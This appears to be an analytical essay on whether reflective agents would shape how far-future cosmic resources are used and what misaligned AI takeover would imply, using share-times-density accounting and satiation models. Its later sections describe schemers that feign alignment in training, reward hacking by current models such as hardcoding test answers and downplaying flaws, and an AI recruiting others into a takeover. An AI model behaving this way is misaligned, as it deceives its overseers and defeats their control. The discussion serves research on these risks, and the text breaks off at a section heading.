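# Would reflective agents decide how the far future's resources are used, and what follows for AI takeover

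## What is being compared

If AI systems surpass humans at nearly every kind of work and a civilisation from Earth spreads through space, humans or AIs will decide what to do with the galaxies it reaches. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much it matters which of them decides. Some expect agents who think hard about what is good to end up with a substantial part of the galaxies, and expect that part to hold most of the future's value. They also expect that AIs that seized control would use those same galaxies for something close to worthless. Others expect such AIs to do about as well as people would. Still others doubt that people would do especially well if they stayed in charge.

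The debate is about cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. The supply is limited because the expansion of space carries most distant galaxies away faster than any ship could follow. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what humanity might keep once AIs surpass it, gives the number of reachable galaxies as about 4 billion, a figure from a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg on how intelligent life might spread between galaxies. That is roughly half a galaxy for every person now alive. Some estimates are several times higher, but the exact number matters little to the comparison, since humans and AIs would draw on the same stock.

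Reflection, in this debate, means a sustained effort to find out what is good, or what one should want, with a willingness to change one's aims as a result. The willingness matters as much as the effort. A superintelligent system that spends a million years working out how to get more of what it already wants has not reflected, and neither has a billionaire who hires moral philosophers to defend what he had already decided to do.

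Reflection does not require a belief in objective moral facts. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) suggests that where a moral realist speaks of the correct moral view, an antirealist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Two careful thinkers are at least looking for the same thing if there are moral facts, but if there are none, they may both reflect as well as anyone could and still want different futures. In that case, reflective agents controlling the galaxies is good news only for someone whose own reflection would have led to similar preferences.

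An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, whether or not what they want is good. For example, if it serves someone who wants to fill ten thousand galaxies with monuments to himself, it will try to build them.

### Four outcomes

Most people hope for broad human control with aligned AI, where many people and institutions keep control of the future and AIs work for them. Elections, markets, laws and bargaining still determine who gets what, even if AIs do nearly all the labour and much of the advising. This outcome does not guarantee that anybody reflects.

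In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. The AI may be perfectly aligned with the people giving the orders, which is what makes the takeover possible. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for the research organisation Forethought, compares this danger with the more familiar one of AIs taking over for their own ends.

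A misaligned AI takeover happens when AI systems with aims their developers did not intend gain lasting control over the future against human wishes. Those aims might be narrow, such as a craving for the signal that scored the AI's behaviour in training, or they might be a jumble of drives that a person would recognise. Humans need not die out. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs care slightly about humanity, keep people alive and comfortable because doing so takes few resources, and take nearly all the cosmic resources for themselves.

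An AI takeover could be aligned, meaning that the AI gains lasting control and uses it for what humans want, or would want on reflection. Davidson describes how something close to this could happen. Developers try to give an AI good values and also to make it corrigible, so that it lets humans correct it and does not grab power. They might partly succeed at the values and fail at corrigibility. An AI that takes over is not corrigible, but Davidson counts this as only moderate evidence that its values are also bad. Because the values in his sketch are only partly right, the difference between an aligned and a misaligned takeover is one of degree.

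Two possible futures don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. In the first, humans lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thought. The result could still resemble a misaligned takeover if the remaining institutions serve no human purpose. In the second, humans hand over power on purpose. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. An AI would then be in control with human consent, and humans would have chosen this arrangement for the sake of its reflection. Who holds power and whether the holder reflects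 are therefore separate questions.

It also matters which humans and which AIs are being compared. Davidson points out that it would be a mistake to compare the average AI with the average person, because the sort of agent that seizes the world is probably not average. MacAskill makes a similar point about broad human control, borrowed from the economist Philip Trammell: a world that only just escapes catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated and vulnerable, so its future is probably worse than the typical future in which humans survive. Someone deciding whether to work on preventing an AI takeover should therefore compare the takeover with the rather shaky human world that would replace it, not with a utopia.

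### Whose point of view

People who ask what becomes of distant galaxies usually start from a moral view on which twice as many good lives are about twice as good, no matter how far away or how late they occur. The best-known example is total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of wellbeing in them. On such a view, everything that will ever happen on Earth matters very little compared with what happens in 4 billion galaxies.

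On a scale-sensitive view, AI takeover also differs from an asteroid strike. If an asteroid kills everyone, the galaxies stay empty of anything from Earth. If AIs kill or sideline everyone, the AIs remain and will probably use the galaxies for something. Whether the loss is total then depends on what they use them for.

Other moral views focus on people, mostly those alive today or soon to be born. On these views, a takeover is bad whatever happens in distant galaxies, even if AIs build a wonderful civilisation there. It may kill people, and it takes away the survivors' say over their own future. People who value the survival of the human species for its own sake would take the same view of any takeover that ended in human extinction.

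The two kinds of view differ most if humans survive a takeover and live well, for a very long time, on the resources of a single galaxy. That is more than enough matter for the people now alive, so someone who cares about them would object to the lost freedom instead, while someone who cares about scale would object that humanity has kept only one part in 4 billion and that how well the future goes depends almost entirely on what the AIs do with the rest. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds a reason why people attached to humanity's own descendants might also mind having so small a share. Matter limits how much a mind can compute and, after the last stars burn out, how long a civilisation can last, so a small share limits what those descendants could become.

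Most people hold some mixture of these views. MacAskill, who writes mainly about long-run value, accepts that special obligations to people alive today also count, and that they generally favour preventing catastrophe. So if misaligned AIs would put the galaxies to good use, that would remove one reason to oppose a takeover, and the largest one for people who care about scale, but it would not make a takeover acceptable.

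### Share times density

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep the arguments straight. Call the moral value that a use of resources produces per unit of resources its value density, as judged by some stated moral view. The value of a future is then the sum, over all the uses in it, of the share of resources each use takes multiplied by its density:

V = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Each s is a share, each d is a density, and the shares add up to 1. Untouched resources count as a use with density zero.

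Suppose, using invented numbers, that reflective agents hold 10% of the resources and use them at density 100, while everyone else uses the other 90% at density 1. The total is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9. The reflective agents supply 10 of those 10.9 units, or about 92%, and everyone else supplies only about 8%.

The percentage of all value that comes from the reflective share is sensitive to both the size of that share and the ratio of its density to everyone else's. The table gives this percentage for different sizes and ratios.

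| Reflective share of resources | Density ratio 2 | Density ratio 10 | Density ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

If careful, deliberate attempts to do good produce 100 times as much value per unit of resources as ordinary uses, a minority making such attempts with one hundredth of the resources still accounts for about half the total value. If the ratio is only 2, even a minority with a tenth of the resources adds little to the total. The importance of such a minority therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

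The accounting assumes that value is additive, so a second galaxy of good lives adds as much as the first. On bounded moral views, more of a good thing adds little past some point, so a modest share of the universe might achieve most of the possible value. Densities can also be negative. If 10% of the resources were used in ways that produced suffering at density −100, they would cancel the whole contribution of the reflective tenth. Density depends on the moral view used to judge it, so the same galaxy can score 100 on one view and nothing on another.

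MacAskill uses a coarser calculation, which shows why the finer one is useful. He multiplies the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided. He counts misaligned AI takeover, like extinction, as such a loss, with a value of roughly zero. For illustration, he assumes an 80% chance of avoiding that loss and a surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the remaining risk would then gain 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Raising surviving futures to the best feasible value would gain 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

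Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the entire 20% risk is misaligned takeover, and that such a takeover leads to a future worth 5% of the best one instead of zero. The gain from preventing it drops by half, to 1%. If the takeover future were worth 10%, the gain would vanish, at least on a view that considers only scale. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether the takeover future is worth zero, and judging that requires examining its shares and densities.

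### Three claims that come apart

Arguments for keeping humans in control of the far future often run three claims together:

1. Reflective agents will control a large share of cosmic resources.
2. That share will hold most of the future's value.
3. The share will be larger if humans keep control than if AIs take it.

The three claims need different kinds of support. The claim about how much reflective agents control is a forecast about power and about what people and AIs will trade, fight over or leave alone. Whether their part holds most of the value depends on both its size and the density ratio, which is partly a question of ethics and partly a question of what physics allows someone to build. Whether humans would leave more room for reflection than AIs would depends on what training does to an AI's aims and on which humans end up with power.

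One can accept the first two claims and reject the third. In the earlier illustration, if AIs also devote 10% of the resources to reflective uses at density 100 after a takeover, reflective agents still supply 92% of the value, and the future is worth 10.9 whether humans or AIs are in charge. If the AIs' reflective share is 1%, their future is worth 1.99, less than a fifth of the human one. If it is 20%, their future is worth 20.8, nearly twice the human one. Even a proof that reflection matters enormously would not establish which of these cases is the real one.

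The comparison depends on what reflective agents conclude as well as on the size of their share. AIs might reflect as much as humans and still reach conclusions that a human, also after long reflection, would rate at density 5. Their 10% would then contribute 0.5 units instead of 10, for a total of 1.4. Someone who thinks all careful reflection leads to the same conclusions can ignore this possibility, but an antirealist has more reason to worry about it.

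The main participants have mostly argued about different parts of this picture. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan 2021), argued in 2018 that some misaligned AIs might make acceptable successors, though he much preferred aligned AI because it leaves people time to reflect. In 2024 Matthew Barnett argued that, on total utilitarian grounds, misaligned AIs might do about as well as humans. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied the same year that most value would come from agents who deliberately try to create it, and that he expected reflective humans to end up closer to his own values than AIs would. In 2025 Davidson leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. The same year, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that humanity will probably miss most of the future's potential value even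 if it avoids catastrophe.

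## The case that reflective agents would produce most of the future's value

Greenblatt was replying to Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), where a key consideration was whether misaligned AIs would be less likely than the alternatives to be conscious or to bring conscious beings about. If huge numbers of AIs are going to do the future's work, it seems natural for a total utilitarian to ask whether the workers feel anything. Greenblatt thought this was mostly the wrong place to look. He expected the workers to supply very little of the future's value, whoever is in charge, for roughly these reasons:

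1. Over time, some humans and some AIs will reflect on what they want, and will consider using resources in quite different ways.
2. These agents will become much smarter, or will at least have much smarter advisers, and they may have an extremely long time to think.
3. Running the economy will take only a tiny fraction of the available computation. Only part of that fraction will matter morally, and it will matter much less per unit than computation that someone has designed to be valuable.
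4. Selfish consumption won't add much either, because selfish agents mostly don't want to create large numbers of other happy beings.
5. So the vast majority of value will come from agents who are trying to produce it.

Greenblatt applied this argument to both aligned and unaligned AI. If AIs seized control and some of them tried to make the world good, those AIs would account for most of the value in their future, just as the people who try would account for most of it in ours. He also thought that ordinary selfishness roughly cancels out of the comparison, since humans and AIs might both be mostly selfish. The comparison would then depend on how good the thoughtful minority's projects are on each side. Selfishness cancels out only if the selfish shares are about equal, however. He said none of this makes a clear case that misaligned AIs would do worse.

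### How much of this he argues for

Greenblatt wrote these points as quick notes, and he supports some much better than others. To support the claim that some people will reflect, he says he thinks people who profess an interest in reflection and in doing good on a large scale already hold a non-trivial share of the world's wealth. He thinks the case is stronger if one counts groups with influence over AI. He isn't certain of this and gives no figures.

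He states without argument that such people will have better advice, but this is hard to deny once AIs outperform humans at nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), expect each person to be able to run billions of reflection processes, each simulating millions of years of thought. However, people could have access to all this reflection and never use it.

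The conclusion depends most on the claims about the economy, and Greenblatt mostly asserts those. He doesn't estimate how much computation the economy will use, or how much of that computation will run minds that feel anything. Instead, he offers a general expectation that people in the future will get particular things mainly because somebody tried to make those things, since optimisation is so powerful.

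Suppose AIs run a fleet of mining ships whose designer wants cheap ore. If producing it happens to require minds with feelings, nobody will have chosen those feelings for being good, and the designer would probably leave them out if that saved 1% on energy. Someone who cares about good experiences would use the same energy to run the best minds she knew how to make.

The three discounts in Greenblatt's claim about the economy multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy takes 1% of all computation, a tenth of that runs workers that feel anything, and those workers produce a hundredth as much value per unit of computation as minds designed to produce value. The workers then produce 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one hundred-thousandth, of the value that all computation could produce. Altruists with only 10% of the computation would produce 10,000 times as much as the workers. Even if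 each of the three fractions were ten times larger, the altruists would still produce ten times as much. So this step of the argument is fairly robust even though nobody knows the real numbers, unless the economy needs a great many minds that are nearly as well off as minds can be.

People do choose selfish consumption for the sake of their own happiness. Greenblatt argues, though, that the roughly ten billion humans he pictures are probably very inefficient at producing moral value if they only look after themselves. If each of them had a life a thousand times better than any life today, that would equal ten trillion ordinary good lives. Our galaxy alone has at least 100 billion stars, so a population of 100 per star would match that total. Barnett replies that selfish happiness counts for as much as any other kind, but this doesn't affect Greenblatt's point unless selfish agents want enormous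 numbers of copies of themselves. Greenblatt found the case of AIs less clear, since it depends on what it means for an AI to be selfish.

### Could good outcomes arrive by accident?

Hardly anyone in history set out to enrich the whole world, but the world became far richer because people traded for their own benefit, and both sides of a trade can gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the most valuable futures also came about without anyone aiming at them, unless something ties what people want for themselves to what is good overall.

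MacAskill and Moorhouse can think of one way self-interest might lead people towards what is valuable. If value consists in good experiences, and people tend to recognise an experience as good once they have it, then selfish people might all come to seek the best experiences available. They see some merit in this argument but doubt that it is enough. The best experiences may be so alien that no present human could have them and remain the same person, much as a bat couldn't learn what being human is like without ceasing to be a bat. Selfish people also have little reason to create additional good lives, and they might create low-value or even miserable ones, such as digital servants, if that suited them.

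The same goes for things that people want as a means to something else. Nearly any ambitious project needs knowledge, for example, so if knowledge is good in itself, the future will contain some of that good whoever runs it. But someone who wants to own as many books as possible will end up with far more than someone who merely finds it useful to be well read.

This whole argument depends on the premise that few possible futures are nearly as good as the best ones. If many different kinds of life are about as good as the best kind, selfish people will create good ones fairly often by accident, and the density ratio between deliberate and accidental value will be small. *Convergence and Compromise* bases the premise on a companion essay's argument that the vast majority of possible experiences deliver less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones do. That supports a ratio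 above 2, but as the earlier table showed, a small minority would need a much higher ratio to supply most of the value.

Greenblatt guesses that if two agents both try to maximise good experiences, each by its own understanding of them, the results of one could easily be 100 times less valuable per unit of computation by the other's standards. If he is right, agents who produce value only by accident should produce even less, since they aren't trying to. But his guess also implies that most people who do try could fall short by a factor of 100.

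Greenblatt's conclusion is about agents who try to produce value, but plenty of agents try without reflecting, such as a zealot who fills a galaxy with temples. Extending the conclusion to reflective agents requires a further premise, that unreflective efforts mostly fail to produce much value. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two kinds of people who might help the poor. Some want to help the poor and believe that doing so is best, but would carry on even if they learned that something else was better. Others want to do whatever is best and would change course. If the most valuable outcomes are few and hard to identify, only the second kind of person has much chance of bringing them about. How much of one another's work these people would value depends on whether they would all change course in the same direction, which the distinction leaves open.

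### When self-interest runs out

Even if deliberate value is very dense, someone has to spend resources on producing it, and most people today are not especially altruistic. According to the satiation argument, they don't need to be. A preference is satiable if further resources do little to satisfy it, and linear if the last unit adds as much as the first. Most of what people want for themselves looks satiable. A second house adds less than the first, and a tenth adds little or nothing. Helping other people looks closer to linear, at least while there are people left to help, since the thousandth person helped gains as much as the first. So as people get richer, we should expect them to spend more of each extra dollar on helping others.

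A simple formula makes this precise. Suppose an agent with wealth W spends c units on itself and g units on altruism, so that c + g = W, and wants to maximise

U = ln(c) + a·g

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount every time c doubles, so going from 1 unit of consumption to 2 pleases the agent as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. Each unit of altruism adds the same small amount, a, however many came before. *Convergence and Compromise* uses a more general version in a footnote, where any curve that keeps flattening can replace the logarithm.

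One more unit of the agent's own consumption adds 1/c, which shrinks as c grows, while one more unit of altruism always adds a. The agent should therefore keep spending on itself as long as 1/c is greater than a, and stop when the two are equal:

1/c = a, so c = 1/a

An agent whose wealth W is more than 1/a units spends exactly 1/a on itself and the rest on altruism, however large W is. An agent with less than 1/a gives nothing. The table shows the split when a is one millionth.

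| Wealth (units) | Spent on itself | Share spent on altruism |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0% |
| 2 million | 1 million | 50% |
| 10 million | 1 million | 90% |
| 10¹² | 1 million | 99.9999% |

With 10¹² units, the agent spends one millionth of the total on itself. With 100,000 units, the same agent would have looked completely selfish. The strength of the altruism doesn't matter much either. If a were a thousand times smaller, the agent would spend a billion units on itself, still only a thousandth of the total. This part of the argument is attractive because it would make most people major benefactors without any improvement in their character.

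But the argument needs altruism to be linear, and a lot of altruism is not. Someone who gives to end malaria has no reason to keep giving to that cause once malaria is gone. Suppose giving satiates in the same way as consumption, so the agent maximises ln(c) + b·ln(g), where c is consumption, g is giving and b is the weight on giving. One more unit of giving adds b/g, and one more unit of consumption adds 1/c. Setting these equal gives g = b·c, so the agent gives away the fraction b/(1 + b) of its wealth. If b is 1/19, that is 5%, however wealthy the agent is. For a very rich agent, how quickly its altruism satiates matters much more than how strong it was at the start.

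### Self-interest that never runs out

Self-interested preferences can be linear too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone can coherently value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Someone might also collect galaxies just to own them, want more and more shrines to their own image, or care only about having more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival.

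To see what this does to the satiation argument, add a term to the formula. Let s be the units the agent spends on copies of itself, and let each of them add k:

U = ln(c) + a·g + k·s

Ordinary consumption still levels off. The agent then spends everything that remains on altruism if a is larger than k, or on copies if k is larger. If a is one millionth and k is 1.01 millionths, the agent spends about 990,000 units on ordinary comforts, the rest on copies, and nothing on altruism at any level of wealth. If k is 0.99 millionths, the agent spends everything above the first million units on altruism and nothing on copies. A 2% difference in the taste for copies therefore determines where nearly all of the agent's resources go. Real people are unlikely to divide their resources so sharply, but in the formula everything left after ordinary consumption goes to the steepest linear preference, and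 the satiation argument gives no reason to think that preference is altruistic. A preference with increasing returns, such as a collector's excitement as the set nears completion, would eventually outweigh any linear one.

This spending is especially wasteful when rivalry drives it. Suppose the agent cares about how far its spending on monuments exceeds a rival's, so that the last term becomes k·(s − r), where r is what the rival spends. The agent can't control r, so each extra unit it spends still adds k, and it spends the same amount as before. If the rival has the same wealth and preferences, both put nearly everything into monuments and neither gets ahead.

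MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if anyone makes deliberate decisions about cosmic resources, most will go to whichever preferences satiate most slowly. They take this as a reason to expect altruism to get a larger share than it does today, but not as a strong reason to expect it to get most of the resources. They roughly guess that if 1 person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists might be about 10 in N among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. So if one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people who still want more once everybody is extremely rich.

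This guess balances two considerations. Hardly anyone today has preferences on a cosmic scale, and the few who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But great wealth and superintelligent advice could lead many more kinds of people to discover that they have linear preferences, including selfish linear preferences. The tenfold advantage helps altruists, but it doesn't bring them close to a majority unless they were already fairly common.

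Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, predicted that people with aligned AI would use it mainly to raise their own consumption. A commenter asked him what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now. The commenter suspected that selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was much richer, so moral aims would dominate the use of resources, but acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination. Barnett replied that people today are much richer than their ancestors and don't obviously give away a larger fraction of their income. He added that the debate wasn't settled.

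*Aligned AI is dual use technology*, an essay about who would benefit from AI that does what its controllers want, sides with Barnett. It compares people who hope for universal generosity to a peasant in 1023 who expects the French of 2023 to be so rich that nobody outside France dies of a preventable disease. However rich people become, they could always spend a bit more on extending their own lives before the universe runs out of usable energy. One commenter couldn't see what difference having tens of thousands of stars instead of two or three would make to a Californian. Another replied that the Californian could live for 10,000 units of time instead of two or three, and that an AI adviser would take this into account even if the Californian didn't feel the difference.

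The reply is right that ordinary wishes can lead to linear ones. Few people long for a second galaxy, but most would accept another good year of life, and an adviser could keep offering one. It is much harder to say whether people would value the billionth year as much as the eightieth. A person who changes a great deal over that time may come to see her later self as somebody else, and her wish to keep that self alive would then start to look like altruism.

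### What rich people do with their money now

The available evidence gives the satiation argument limited support. It comes from people who are rich by present standards, because nobody has yet owned resources on the scale of a galaxy.

Barnett cites 2019 US data in which only 3.1% of household spending went to voluntary gifts and charity. At that rate, a household that spends $100,000 a year gives away $3,100. If its members had the logarithmic wants and linear altruism of the first formula, their own consumption would already have stopped growing, at $96,900. With $100 million a year, they would still spend $96,900 on themselves and give away the other 99.9%. Very rich people don't behave like this. They may be less altruistic than the household, or want more for themselves than a logarithm allows. Or their giving may satiate too, as in the version with a constant share, which fits better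 with MacAskill and Moorhouse's remark that wealth and the proportion people give are hardly correlated.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at around $16 trillion. A 5% real return would yield $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that return. People with more than $30 million gave perhaps $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so if they give in proportion to their wealth, they gave between $40 billion and $50 billion. As a rough check, the 50 biggest donors in the US gave about $16 billion in 2024, and about a third of all billionaires live there.

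In the comments on *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, Barnett cited a *Forbes* count that also came to about 6% but measures something different. *Forbes* found that the 400 richest Americans in 2023 had given away more than $250 billion over their lives, less than 6% of their combined net worth at the time. The count misses anyone who gave away so much that they dropped off the list.

| Giving | Compared with | Share |
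|---|---|---|
| Billionaires, per year | Their total wealth | about 0.3% |
| Billionaires, per year | Their estimated income | about 6% |
| Billionaires, per year | Everything they spend or give away, leaving out savings | perhaps 20–50% |
| 400 richest Americans, lifetime | Their net worth in 2023 | under 6% |

The range of 20–50% comes from a footnote in *Convergence and Compromise*, which notes that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income and that their personal consumption is hard to estimate. This range may be the most relevant figure for the satiation argument, since saved money hasn't yet gone to any final use. But some billionaires may keep their savings because they enjoy owning things, and that kind of linear self-interest would defeat the argument.

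Greenblatt's evidence sounds much more encouraging. He observes that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and he guesses that the fractions will grow. Pledges can be large while yearly giving is small, because a pledge covers part of a future fortune and yearly giving counts only money already given. A man with $10 billion might earn 5% a year, give away 6% of those earnings, reinvest the rest and promise 90% of his fortune at death. After 30 years, ignoring his living costs, he has given about $2 billion and owns nearly $40 billion. If he then dies and keeps his promise, another $36 billion or so goes to charity, and his yearly giving makes up only about 5% of the total. If he changes his mind before he dies, charity gets only the $2 billion he has already given.

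Pledges have another problem as a guide to the far future. Barnett discounts gifts at death because the dead have no realistic selfish use for money, short of leaving it in a trust while they are cryonically frozen. If people give away their fortunes because they will die, those who expect to live for a billion years may never do so. A commenter replied that the inability of today's billionaires to buy longer lives doesn't matter much unless people will want more than 10³⁰ years in total, counting years that copies live in parallel. That is a fair answer if the desire for more life can be satisfied, but this is the point in dispute.

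Another commenter complained that the essay extrapolates from wealth differences of one or two orders of magnitude to differences of perhaps forty. Billionaires extend the observed range by several orders of magnitude, but most of the forty remain unobserved. Someone whose consumption levels off at the scale of a solar system would look entirely selfish at every level of wealth that anyone has ever had. Present data therefore makes the satiation argument equally hard to support or refute.

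Much of Greenblatt's case holds even on the low figures. One commenter took them to suggest a naive guess that around 10% of resources would go to altruism, and was more optimistic than that for other reasons. If only 6% of cosmic resources went to deliberate attempts to do good, and those attempts produced 100 times as much value per unit of resources as everything else, they would still supply about 86% of all value. With a ratio of 10, they would supply about 39%. So anyone who accepts a very high ratio doesn't need the satiation argument to conclude that most value comes from people who aim at it.

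This defence has a weak point: it counts every charitable dollar as an attempt of the right kind. Much of what people give today goes to hospitals, universities, churches and the relief of poverty, and someone who gives to a children's hospital has usually not considered how distant galaxies should be used. If only one altruistic dollar in twenty went to uses with 100 times the ordinary density of value, and the rest did no better than ordinary consumption, those uses would receive 0.3% of resources and supply about 23% of the value.

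## The case that AIs seizing control would waste the resources

How much a misaligned takeover would waste depends on what the AIs want and how much matter and energy they could use in pursuing it. People who expect waste think the AIs' aims would come from how developers score them in training, and would therefore have little to do with anyone's good. But an AI that wants a high score may have no use for a second galaxy, so what happens to the other galaxies could depend on what else it wants.

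Developers train a modern AI in two broad stages. It first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a person, a program or another AI gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training software adjusts the AI so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely. Nobody writes an aim into the AI at either stage. The AI develops aims because acting on them tends to earn high rewards, and very different aims can earn equally high rewards.

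Suppose the task is to repair a program, and the grader runs ten tests on the result. An AI will try to make all ten pass whether it wants to help the user, wants a high score, or secretly wants to cover the Earth in solar panels and knows that it has to get through training first. All three kinds of AI get the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the helpful one.

### What training could leave an AI wanting

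*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, applies the biological idea of fitness to an AI's aims. An aim is fit if acting on it in training makes the aim likely to survive and to guide the AI in deployment, when people use the AI for real work. A fitness-seeker is an AI that wants that survival for its own sake, or wants something that leads almost directly to it, such as reward.

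The most familiar fitness-seeker wants high reward on the current episode. An episode is the set of actions that share a reward, such as everything the AI does between receiving the broken program and getting the test results. A narrower kind cares only about the payoff that follows a single action, which researchers call the return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that, when below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to be the AI that does the work in deployment, and will give up reward if a high score would get it removed.

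AIs that aren't fitness-seekers could score just as well. A schemer has a long-term goal, which may be almost anything, and plays along in training so it can gain the power to pursue that goal later. A kludge is a patchwork of drives, such as the desire to pass tests and the desire to please users, that happen to add up to high scores. An AI may also mix several of these, and Redwood Research expects real motives to be impure.

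Nobody knows which of these aims training will favour. Redwood's argument against schemers is that a schemer needs an extra thought, roughly "score well because it serves my real goal", which never improves its score. Training might gradually remove that thought and leave an AI that simply wants to score well. Anders, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, considers AIs that want reward on the current episode the most likely kind of reward-seeker, but finds it moderately likely that some AIs will want reward beyond the episode and will protect this aim from further training. Redwood regards it as far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. For instance, if developers tell an AI during training that it may exploit flaws in the grading, it can score well by doing so and still be following instructions.

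Developers' corrections could change the mixture of aims. If they catch an AI chasing reward and train that behaviour away, the result might be a helpful AI or an influence-seeker that has learned what gets an AI removed. The aims of an AI capable of taking over could therefore differ a good deal from those researchers can see today.

### Signs of score-seeking in current models

Some current behaviour looks like score-seeking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that AIs routinely write the expected answers to tests straight into a program, train a model on the data meant for testing it, and play down problems in their work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking.

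Simpler systems did comparable things years ago. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts several cases. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, and it exploited this badly chosen reward by learning to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, which matched the reward only in the conditions of its training. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Either problem could leave a more capable AI with an aim that nobody intended.

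Cheating alone doesn't reveal what an AI is aiming for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training selects motives, points out that fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all exploit a grader when doing so is rewarded. But AIs with different aims would behave differently when circumstances change. A capable AI that really wants reward has a reason to look for new ways of getting it, including ways no AI has tried. An AI with a bundle of habits tuned to its training tasks is less likely to carry out an unprecedented plan competently.

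One proposed experiment would separate some of these aims. Developers would honestly offer the AI control of its own training inside an isolated computer, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about current reward should accept, even if the developers would then never deploy it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline and keep its aims hidden. But the AI may not believe the offer, and developers who train against the wrong answer may teach it to disbelieve such offers.

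The conditions under which researchers observe misbehaviour also matter. Greenblatt documented misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Redwood Research thinks much of it probably arose because he gave them large, very difficult tasks that a model may be unable to complete without cheating or lying. The UK's AI Security Institute describes two criticisms of such findings. The first is that researchers find worrying behaviour by searching for it, so its frequency in ordinary use is unclear. The second is that much of this behaviour has innocent explanations. For example, a model may delete an important file because its instructions conflict.

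Even a perfect study of cheating would leave a large gap, because no tester can safely give an AI control of the world to see what it does with it. Every test takes place while people hold power, a grader may be watching, and developers can retrain the model. A takeover would end all three conditions. Redwood distinguishes AIs that would keep acting as though they might be in training, whatever the evidence, from AIs that would act on other motives once they thought the scoring had stopped. Testing the second kind of AI mostly shows what it wants while it expects a score, but the use of the galaxies would depend on what it wants afterwards.

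### What each kind would do with a galaxy

The different aims imply very different appetites for resources.

| What the AI wants | Its use for a galaxy after a takeover |
|---|---|
| High reward on the current episode | None once the episode ends |
| To be the AI doing the work | Little at first, perhaps a great deal if it wants its influence to last |
| Reward at its maximum for ever | Protection for the reward signal |
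| A long-range goal unrelated to reward | Whatever advances the goal |
| A patchwork of things | Whatever its least satiable drive calls for |

An AI that cares only about one episode almost certainly wouldn't take over the world if that episode were a short coding task, but it might treat months of work as a single episode. Redwood Research argues that once such an AI was capable enough, controlling the outcome by force might be more reliable than trusting people to grant it, even though people could easily have done so. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses reward-seeking as its leading example of an unintended aim that would take little to satisfy.

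Suppose an AI seizes control only to guarantee a good result from a review on Friday. By Saturday it has no goals left, so it has no reason to build spaceships or even to stay in charge. Its takeover would count as lasting only if it had done something irreversible, such as killing everyone who could have taken power back. Otherwise the survivors or some other AI would get the galaxies.

That other AI may have been involved from the start. Redwood describes how one ambitious AI could recruit many unambitious ones by promising each of them reward after a successful takeover. The promise would be believable because keeping it would take almost no resources. Nearly all the AIs in the rebellion might then be reward-seekers, while the only one with plans for the galaxies wanted something other than reward.

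Influence-seekers are harder to predict. Once an AI has total power, nobody can replace it, and its original aim is about as secure as it can be. Redwood suggests a similar process could begin earlier. After developers deploy an influence-seeker, it can't gain much more influence in the near term, so a slight interest in the distant future may start to guide its decisions. This is the satiation argument applied to an AI that wants influence instead of a person who wants houses.

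A schemer is the simplest case. If it wants solar panels and values each additional one as much as the last, it will build them wherever it can. The galaxies will then hold as much value per unit of resources as solar panels do. A schemer's goal could be almost anything, so it would take a lot of luck for it to be a good one.

### Guarding the signal for ever

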